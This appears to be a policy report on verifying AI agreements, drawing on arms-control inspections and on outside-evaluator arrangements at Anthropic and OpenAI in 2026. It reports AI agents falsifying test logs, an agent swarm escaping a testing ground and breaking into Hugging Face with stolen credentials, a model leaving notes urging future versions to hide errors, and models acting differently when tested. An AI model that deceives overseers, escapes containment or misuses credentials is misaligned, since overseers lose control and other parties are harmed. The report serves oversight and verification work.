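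The 68 and 95 per cent figures do not cover undeclared sites. *Statistics applied to safeguards* describes sampling as a way to draw inferences about the declared items in a facility. If half of all violators would use an undeclared site, and nobody is looking for such sites, a 95 per cent chance of detection at declared sites gives an overall chance of about 48 per cent.

### Looking for what nobody declared

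Random sampling covers only the sites that inspectors know about. To find hidden sites, inspectors can look for things such a site would need and check whether the declared sites account for them. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing chip imports with the needs of the declared data centres, and tracking large payments to chip makers. They note that economists have similarly questioned China's reported growth by comparing it with energy consumption. A violator could respond by buying through shell companies, using older chips, or putting the data centre inside a power station, where heavy electricity use looks normal.

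Power readings also help at declared sites. About 100,000 H100s draw 100 megawatts, so if a site of that size reports that it is idle while drawing 90, its operator needs to explain the discrepancy. But if the meter and the estimate together have a 5 per cent margin of error, 5,000 chips can run undetected. They would need 19 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips at twenty such sites, working together, would need 29 days, so inspectors should add up the unexplained power across all of a party's sites. Power readings also indicate only how heavily chips are being used, not what they are computing.

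Whistleblowers can report violations that meters miss. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that gives people who report financial violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million. Money is less useful to an engineer who risks prison for informing on their own government, so an AI agreement would also need safe reporting channels and perhaps a promise of asylum. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public reporting, which also protects company secrets.

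The number of people involved matters most. If each insider has a 2 per cent chance of reporting a hidden project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year is 98 per cent with 200 insiders and 18 per cent with ten. Real insiders are not independent, since a government would select them for loyalty and watch them. Interviews also help because a false story is harder to keep consistent when more people have to tell it.

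Finding nothing is also evidence, but its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden site, and a search would find such a site 60 per cent of the time. If inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The IAEA's *broader conclusion* about a state accordingly requires that the agency has found "no indications" of undeclared material or activities, which is weaker than proof that there are none.

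### Evidence in time

If a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29 days on 100,000 chips. A developer that knows inspectors come once a quarter can start the day after they leave and finish two months before they return.

Surprise visits help less than they might seem to. In the table, inspectors have a 1 in 91 chance of arriving on any given day, so they still average four visits a year.

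| Chips | Days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of a visit during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 96% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 3% |

Inspectors must also arrive early enough for the other side to respond. If a response takes two weeks, they have to arrive in the first 15 days of the 29-day run, which has a 15 per cent chance of happening. A later visit could still reveal the run if the logs are accurate, but Daley calls such a finding "information, not a warning" because it would come too late for a response.

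The IAEA has worked on the same problem for plutonium and uranium. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
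| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals come from the 2001 glossary, which allows longer detection times for states about which the agency has drawn its broader conclusion. The agency's 2022 glossary gives the same quantities and conversion times but describes targets the agency sets for each state.

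The estimates assume that the state has already built its facilities and tested its methods, so the time runs from the theft. Even so, a state that steals plutonium metal could finish the parts weeks before the monthly check. The agency also sometimes misses its timeliness goals. FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met them at 85 per cent of facilities with material of the first two kinds.

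An AI agreement could use the same method. Inspectors would assume that a violator already has its code and data ready, so they would count the time from when the chips start running. A site with 100,000 chips would then need a check at least every two weeks, and one with a million chips would need continuous monitoring. Travelling inspectors could not check sites that often, so meters and logs would have to do the routine monitoring, and inspectors would visit to confirm that they are accurate.

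### Is the tested model the one in use?

An assessor who tests a model in March has learned little if the developer releases a different one in April. A signed hash from protected hardware, which Scher and Thiergart suggest, could show whether the two match. The check might go as follows:

1. At the test, a computer hashes the weights together with everything else that affects the model's behaviour, including its standing instructions, its safety filters and the tools it can use.
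2. Each machine that runs the model for users reports a hash of what it has loaded, which its chip signs.
3. The assessor compares the two on randomly chosen machines at random times.

The sampling formula applies here too. If 50 of 1,000 machines run something other than what the developer has shown, checking 57 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating the checks matters because a developer can swap the model an hour after one.

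A hash is too strict for some routine updates. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely but may change the model's behaviour only slightly. The parties have to agree which changes require a new test, or every routine update will look like a violation.

If suitable hardware is not available, the assessor can use ordinary customer accounts to put secret questions to the public service, then compare the answers with those the tested model gave. If the public service runs a different model that would give a clearly different answer to 2 per cent of the questions, the assessor has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one difference in 150 questions. This works only if the developer cannot recognise the assessor's accounts and route their questions to the tested model. Small differences may be harmless, since the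 same model's answers can vary from one chip to another.

Neither method covers copies that the developer runs privately. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so they cannot leave a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely.

### Are the logs complete?

If each log entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can later alter or delete an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. But hashing doesn't reveal events the operator never recorded. Inspectors also need a second record that the operator doesn't control, such as power meter readings or a count of network traffic, and should check it for hours when the chips were busy but the log was empty.

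AI systems may tamper with logs too. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay against licensing AI systems, describes a 2026 OpenAI safety test in which some AI agents learned to falsify parts of the record. The essay is advocacy rather than an investigation, but the log should still be kept where the system under test cannot write to it, because this precaution takes little effort.

Inspectors can compare records of safety incidents with customer complaints, repair requests and staff interviews to estimate how many incidents are missing, since there are no meter readings to check these records against. Suppose a company's log contains 40 incidents, and staff in private interviews describe 20, of which 15 are in the log. The log seems to capture about three in four incidents, so the true total is probably around 53. This estimate is too low if the incidents that managers keep out of the log are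 also the ones that staff are afraid to mention. Inspectors could also stage a few harmless incidents without telling the people who keep the log, and see how many appear in it.

### Three inspections or seven

All these calculations give a probability, and someone has to decide whether it is high enough. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to decide this in the test-ban talks that failed in 1963.

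According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union in August 1960 proposed three inspections a year, against an American suggestion of 20. Arthur Dean, who had led the US delegation, explained the later American numbers in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). He wanted one inspection for every five underground events that seismographs could not identify. Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 such events a year in their country, which implied 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, which implied up to 20. Better instruments then allowed Dean to lower the number to between eight and ten.

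The sampling formula illustrates what was at stake. Suppose there were 60 unidentified events a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of picking a test, if there was one | If there were five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might also have searched the right area and found nothing. The difference between three and seven was still not trivial if the worry was a series of tests, but neither number offered much assurance against a single test.

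Dean also argued that three inspections would in practice amount to one, because the United States would never let itself run out and, after the first, there would be "a great debate" about whether it could use the rest. The two sides also disagreed about whether inspections were a right. The Soviet negotiator, Kuznetsov, spoke of "invitational" inspections, while Dean wanted obligatory ones. Agreeing on five inspections would not have settled that disagreement.

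A misunderstanding made things worse. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Soviet officials left talks with Dean in late 1962 believing he had offered two to four inspections. Khrushchev accepted in December, but the Americans told him they had made no such offer. In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued that March in *Towards a Test Ban* that both sides had now made tacit admissions, Washington that a treaty needed only a few inspections and Moscow that a few would do the Soviet Union no harm. But in July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

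### Who decides what is enough

Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (2003) studied the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. According to Daley, Gallagher argues that instruments limit the plausible answers because their detection limits and false-alarm rates are known, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Gallagher also found that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements.

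The 1963 numbers support this view. Seismology cannot explain why Dean's ratio, though it looks scientific, should be one inspection to five events rather than to four or ten. Politics also entered more directly. In 1962, according to the US State Department, Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he expected Moscow to reject it and take the blame. An American participant quoted by ADST (2016), a diplomatic oral-history archive, remembered wanting inspections so that a ban would be "foolproof", but none of the proposed numbers could have achieved that.

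Washington's traditional standard is less demanding than certainty. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes the Baker–Nitze test, under which a country must be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. This is a better standard than certainty because it ties detection to harm and to the time needed to respond, but it still requires a political judgement about which violations are significant.

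Science can still narrow the dispute. Better instruments gave Dean a real reason to ask for fewer inspections, and instruments that could identify every event would have ended the argument. Gallagher's point is strongest where the evidence leaves a wide range of plausible conclusions. This is now the case for AI, because nobody has measured how well most of the proposed methods work against a state that is trying to cheat.

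Governments could at least state explicitly what they judge to be adequate verification, for example "a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 14 days". Engineers can test such a standard and opponents can attack it openly, whereas "adequate verification" alone is too vague for either. The probability, the compute threshold and the deadline would all be political choices.

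### Does doubt feed on itself?

The parties to an AI agreement may never settle on such numbers if Daley is right about the feedback loop described earlier, in which fear of spying leads one side to restrict access and the resulting doubt leads the other to demand more. AI could speed up this loop and make an agreement harder to reach, because improving software's ability to spot a forbidden run also improves its ability to extract secrets from the same data.

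Whether the loop escalates without limit depends on how strongly each round drives the next. To use an example that is not in Daley's article, suppose one side asks for ten more inspections, the other reacts by withholding data, and the new doubt prompts a request half as large as the last. The requests add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, but never exceed 20. If each request is 90 per cent of the one before, the total approaches 100. The demands grow without limit only if each request is at least as large as the last. Measures that weaken any one step, such as better protection for secrets, can therefore bring the parties to a settlement even if some fear and doubt remain.

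The test-ban talks fit the loop only in part. Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty and domestic pressure among the problems that troubled the talks during the testing moratorium of 1958–61. But American demands fell from 20 inspections to seven, while the Soviet offer went from three to none, back to two or three, and then to none again. Growing American demands therefore cannot explain the final Soviet refusal. The two governments then avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, so it needed no access.

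In a later case, the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement without giving up verification. From 1982 to 1990 they renegotiated the checks for two treaties on underground nuclear explosions, which both had observed but not ratified. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, report that the talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes about Soviet compliance. They also report that people misused technical arguments for political ends. People therefore did exploit technical doubt, as Daley fears, but this did not prevent an agreement.

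Reciprocity can also weaken the loop, because a state has less reason to exaggerate its doubts if it must grant whatever access it demands. American officials lost their enthusiasm for inspections at any site when the INF Treaty was about to give Soviet inspectors the same right.

Daley suggests ways to slow the loop, which he does not claim is inevitable. He would limit what monitors can learn and have both sides test possible ways to cheat against scenarios agreed in advance. Funding for the tests would be disclosed, the tests repeated independently and their margins of error published. Opponents could still object, but would find it harder to present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Soviet negotiators would have disliked doing this work before there was a treaty. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, quotes their ambassador Tsarapkin comparing such early talks about controls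 to an argument over how to store a bearskin while the bear is still in the woods.

History is less encouraging about speed, since the talks on underground explosions took eight years. The physics of an explosion did not change in that time. But if better methods halved the compute needed for a given AI capability every year, as in the earlier illustration, a threshold that the parties proposed at the start of equally long talks would be 256 times too high by the end.

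## What AI developers let outside evaluators see in 2026

No treaty obliges AI developers to admit inspectors, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let a few *embedded evaluators* work in their offices. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have continuing access to a developer's internal systems. Each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated terms with them, and the arguments resembled those in arms control.

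### Access before the pledges

For most of the year, evaluators usually tested a model or read a document, and the developer had a say in what they published. The non-profit evaluator METR published its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and with OpenAI's approval. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a type of contract that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

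Evaluators could still be critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was poor evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

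Outside evaluators gained more access after a serious incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a testing ground. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

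Reuters reports that the two organisations planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they chose to write and redact.

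The same two organisations tried out embedding at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier work, the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything, so readers could not know whether the summary was complete.

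### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

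Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, and that it kept a right of approval only over firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how far either company moved.

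### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside evaluator and a committee of the company's board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The board committee receives the evaluator's reports.

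The accord is voluntary. It appoints no common auditor and does not specify a method of testing or how the reviews should work, though the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. A company could arguably comply by paying for a single review each year that only its board reads. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, welcomes the companies' calls for embedding evaluators and cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". The accord commits Google,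 Meta and xAI to having an outside evaluator, but does not specify whom they admit or what that person may see.

### The two sets of terms

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and Reuters summarises them in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length from the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

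| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with the most access; SecureBio; Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | No end date in Reuters' report | Four months for Apollo |
| Systems and records | For METR, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Depends on the task; can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
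| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | For Apollo, anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold more on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| Interviews | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others |
| Publication | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
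| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to disclose a refusal | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement |

### Anthropic's three tiers

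Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval before they publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can publicly challenge. The third tier, which includes only METR, has similar publication rights and adds access like an employee's.

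SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. The tiers let an evaluator earn trust gradually, which is sensible for a company worried about leaks. But a new evaluator has to prove itself to the company it is judging while it still needs that company's approval to publish.

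METR's six staff embedded at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In return, the team accepts binding confidentiality terms. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

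Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic invited METR, while bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank cannot pick them or send them home.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each organisation a separate task, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out:

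- **Apollo** assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training runs.
- **METR** looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will separately assess monitoring.
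- **Transluce**, a non-profit, looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

Goodfire's work is the furthest from an inspection, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an independent assessor to evaluate a company that might buy it.

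Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is like checking an arms control declaration, because Apollo has definite claims to confirm or reject, and the claims are worth testing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

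The first three claims are negatives, so even deep access can only raise confidence in them, not prove them. To test the third, Apollo has to search records of internal use, and it can find only what those records contain. The second is even weaker, because earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested.

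METR has more freedom in its alignment assessment. OpenAI chose the training run and sets the limits of access, but METR decides what to look for in the run. An assessor with that freedom can find problems that nobody thought to write a claim about.

### What employees may say

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

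The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour, and a published report would give the mistake more authority than it deserves. It also puts OpenAI on record, so a false attestation could seriously damage the company later. But employees are most useful when they know something that the records omit. Apollo cannot verify those statements independently, so OpenAI decides whether the public hears them. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps only a little, because readers will not know whether OpenAI declined to confirm something false, confidential or embarrassing.

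Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list.

Suppose that ten of a company's 500 researchers know about a problem. If assessors interview 25 researchers at random, they have about a 40 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 25, it can reduce that chance to zero. Now suppose that anyone may approach the assessors in private, and that each of the ten independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one comes forward is 89 per cent. If they know the company will hear about it, and this cuts each person's chance of coming forward to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent. These numbers are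 invented, but they illustrate why critics care more about who may start a conversation than about how many interviews take place.

### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which raised the question of whether staff there would be willing to talk. The researchers and OpenAI give different reasons for the dismissals.

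KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers fired by OpenAI allege the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He wrote that this implied he had leaked company secrets, which he says he never did. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, said the company told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissals had made colleagues more afraid to speak.

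OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach went beyond what their letter described, that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. AP notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

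Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared. The effect on other employees depends less on which account is true, because a researcher at OpenAI who reads both will know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute about sensitive information, and that at least two of them connect losing their jobs with talking to outsiders. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an assessor would protect both employees and the company.

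### Why developers set limits

The companies mainly worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both companies may soon sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so a leaked training method would cost them a lot of money.

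METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models because evaluators may also work for other companies, and Anthropic fears leaks. But Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the risk justifies it. It also says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors.

These dangers are real, but the information developers want to protect often overlaps with the evidence evaluators need. For example, a model is harder to monitor when it does more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, and how much it does so depends partly on its architecture. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture may struggle to judge how well monitoring will work on the next model. Companies therefore face a real trade-off between transparency and security, as states do, though the threat comes from competitors rather than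 armies.

OpenAI's further reason is that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet. In a statement to NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company said that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

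### Is it employee-like access?

Critics accept that the access is useful but say it is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has his own dispute with OpenAI, but Von Arx and Mowshowitz reach much the same conclusion from the published terms.

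The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since an employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague and does not leave after four months. OpenAI linked the November agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it calls for an independent evaluator but not for employee-like access. The agreements can therefore meet the accord without fulfilling the pledge.

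Apollo seems to share some of this view. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* reports Apollo's principle that truly independent oversight requires employee-level access, including to training data and evaluation records. Apollo accepted less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. The choice was defensible, because turning the pilot down would have left OpenAI with one fewer critic inside. But the pilot's value as a first step depends on whether OpenAI goes further, and nothing in Apollo's reported terms obliges it to.

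### Measuring the terms against the evaluators' conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 100 people had signed by then, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Reuters later reported more than 200 signatories. Some of them run organisations that do outside evaluations, so they would benefit from generous access and secure funding. The letter's conditions are still a useful standard for comparison because they are specific.

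The first is independence, which rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture doesn't meet this standard at Anthropic because of the business relationship mentioned earlier. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which is much closer to what the letter asks for.

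OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to meeting the letter's call for several evaluators with different expertise. OpenAI has four with separate tasks, while Anthropic has given its highest level of access only to METR. But because OpenAI's four evaluators look at different things, the others may not notice if one makes a mistake. The letter also calls for evaluators to be free to report where their conclusions differ, which is more informative when at least two have examined the same evidence.

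Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what the letter calls for on publication. The letter allows only temporary redactions, to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, customers' data and public safety. Anthropic restricts redactions to narrow categories and lets METR dispute them in public. OpenAI has a broader right to remove confidential evidence, though Apollo may describe the effect of the removals. Reports of the two sets of terms do not mention a date when redacted material becomes public. The letter also calls for direct communication with the company's board. The White House Accord helps with this by requiring a board committee to receive outside evaluators' reports.

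The fourth condition would protect evaluators from retaliation for unwelcome findings by limiting lawsuits and continuing their funding even if the developer is displeased. However, a developer that can end an evaluator's access can retaliate without suing. The letter also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff but sets out no protection for the staff who take part, an issue that the dispute at OpenAI made public.

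The last condition is access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customer and other third-party data. METR's access at Anthropic nearly meets this condition, except for access to the architecture. OpenAI's terms for Apollo do not meet it, because they restrict the claims, models, period and people involved.

METR proposed a shorter list on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's terms at Anthropic seem to provide most of this, which suggests that an evaluator with a strong reputation has some bargaining power even without legal backing.

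The four-level audit scale mentioned earlier, from January 2026, allows a rougher comparison. Its lowest level is a time-limited audit of an AI system, and its highest is continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Apollo's four-month pilot is nearer the bottom in duration, although it gives Apollo access to material, such as training checkpoints, that a basic audit might not include. METR's arrangement at Anthropic ranks higher but still well below the top, because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could keep a project off the systems METR's staff can see, and METR has no reported right to search for hidden projects.

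### No developer may check another

METR now has a team inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it may come to know more about both companies than either knows about the other, but it cannot pass this knowledge on. Each company learns about the other's safeguards only from what METR and the other assessors publish, after the assessed company has made its redactions. If developers adopted the proposed ban on evaluators working at two companies at once, no embedded evaluator could compare the two.

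This limits what the arrangements can do for an agreement between developers. In the bargaining model, the trusted third party reports breaches to the party that worries about them. METR has a separate arrangement with each company, and neither gives the other company a right to be told what METR finds. The assessments also differ in scope. OpenAI chose the claims and training run that its assessors examine, while METR looks more broadly at risk inside Anthropic, so two favourable reports would not show that the companies had kept the same promise.

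OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models once, in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests, and OpenAI published its results that August. The exercise showed that competitors can cooperate on testing, but it was voluntary and covered models that the public could already use. If OpenAI now suspected Anthropic of training a dangerous model in secret, it could ask to see the records, and Anthropic could refuse without breaking any of the terms described here.

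## Terms for an agreement among several AI developers

An agreement among developers would have to give each one the right to know whether the others are keeping their promises, because a developer that slows down while its rivals do not may fall behind them.

### Why slowing down alone is hard

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the safety policy it rewrote in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June its co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, proposed that leading developers should be able to check that rivals around the world had slowed down, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that this would also require agreed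 thresholds and a body with the standing to call a pause, neither of which existed.

In late July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter soon had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It doesn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, its argument is that no single company or country can slow things down alone.

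Suppose a developer gains 5 if every company slows down, but loses 10 if it slows down and even one rival does not. Slowing down is worthwhile only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that all its rivals will comply. If it has four rivals and they decide independently, it must be about 90 per cent sure that each one will comply.

A developer loses less from a short delay than from a long one. On 30 November Anthropic said it had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for other developers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The essay concedes that the delay probably happened, since Anthropic had also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to match the delay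 would want better evidence.

### What people have proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. As the next step, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that the limits might cover the compute used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

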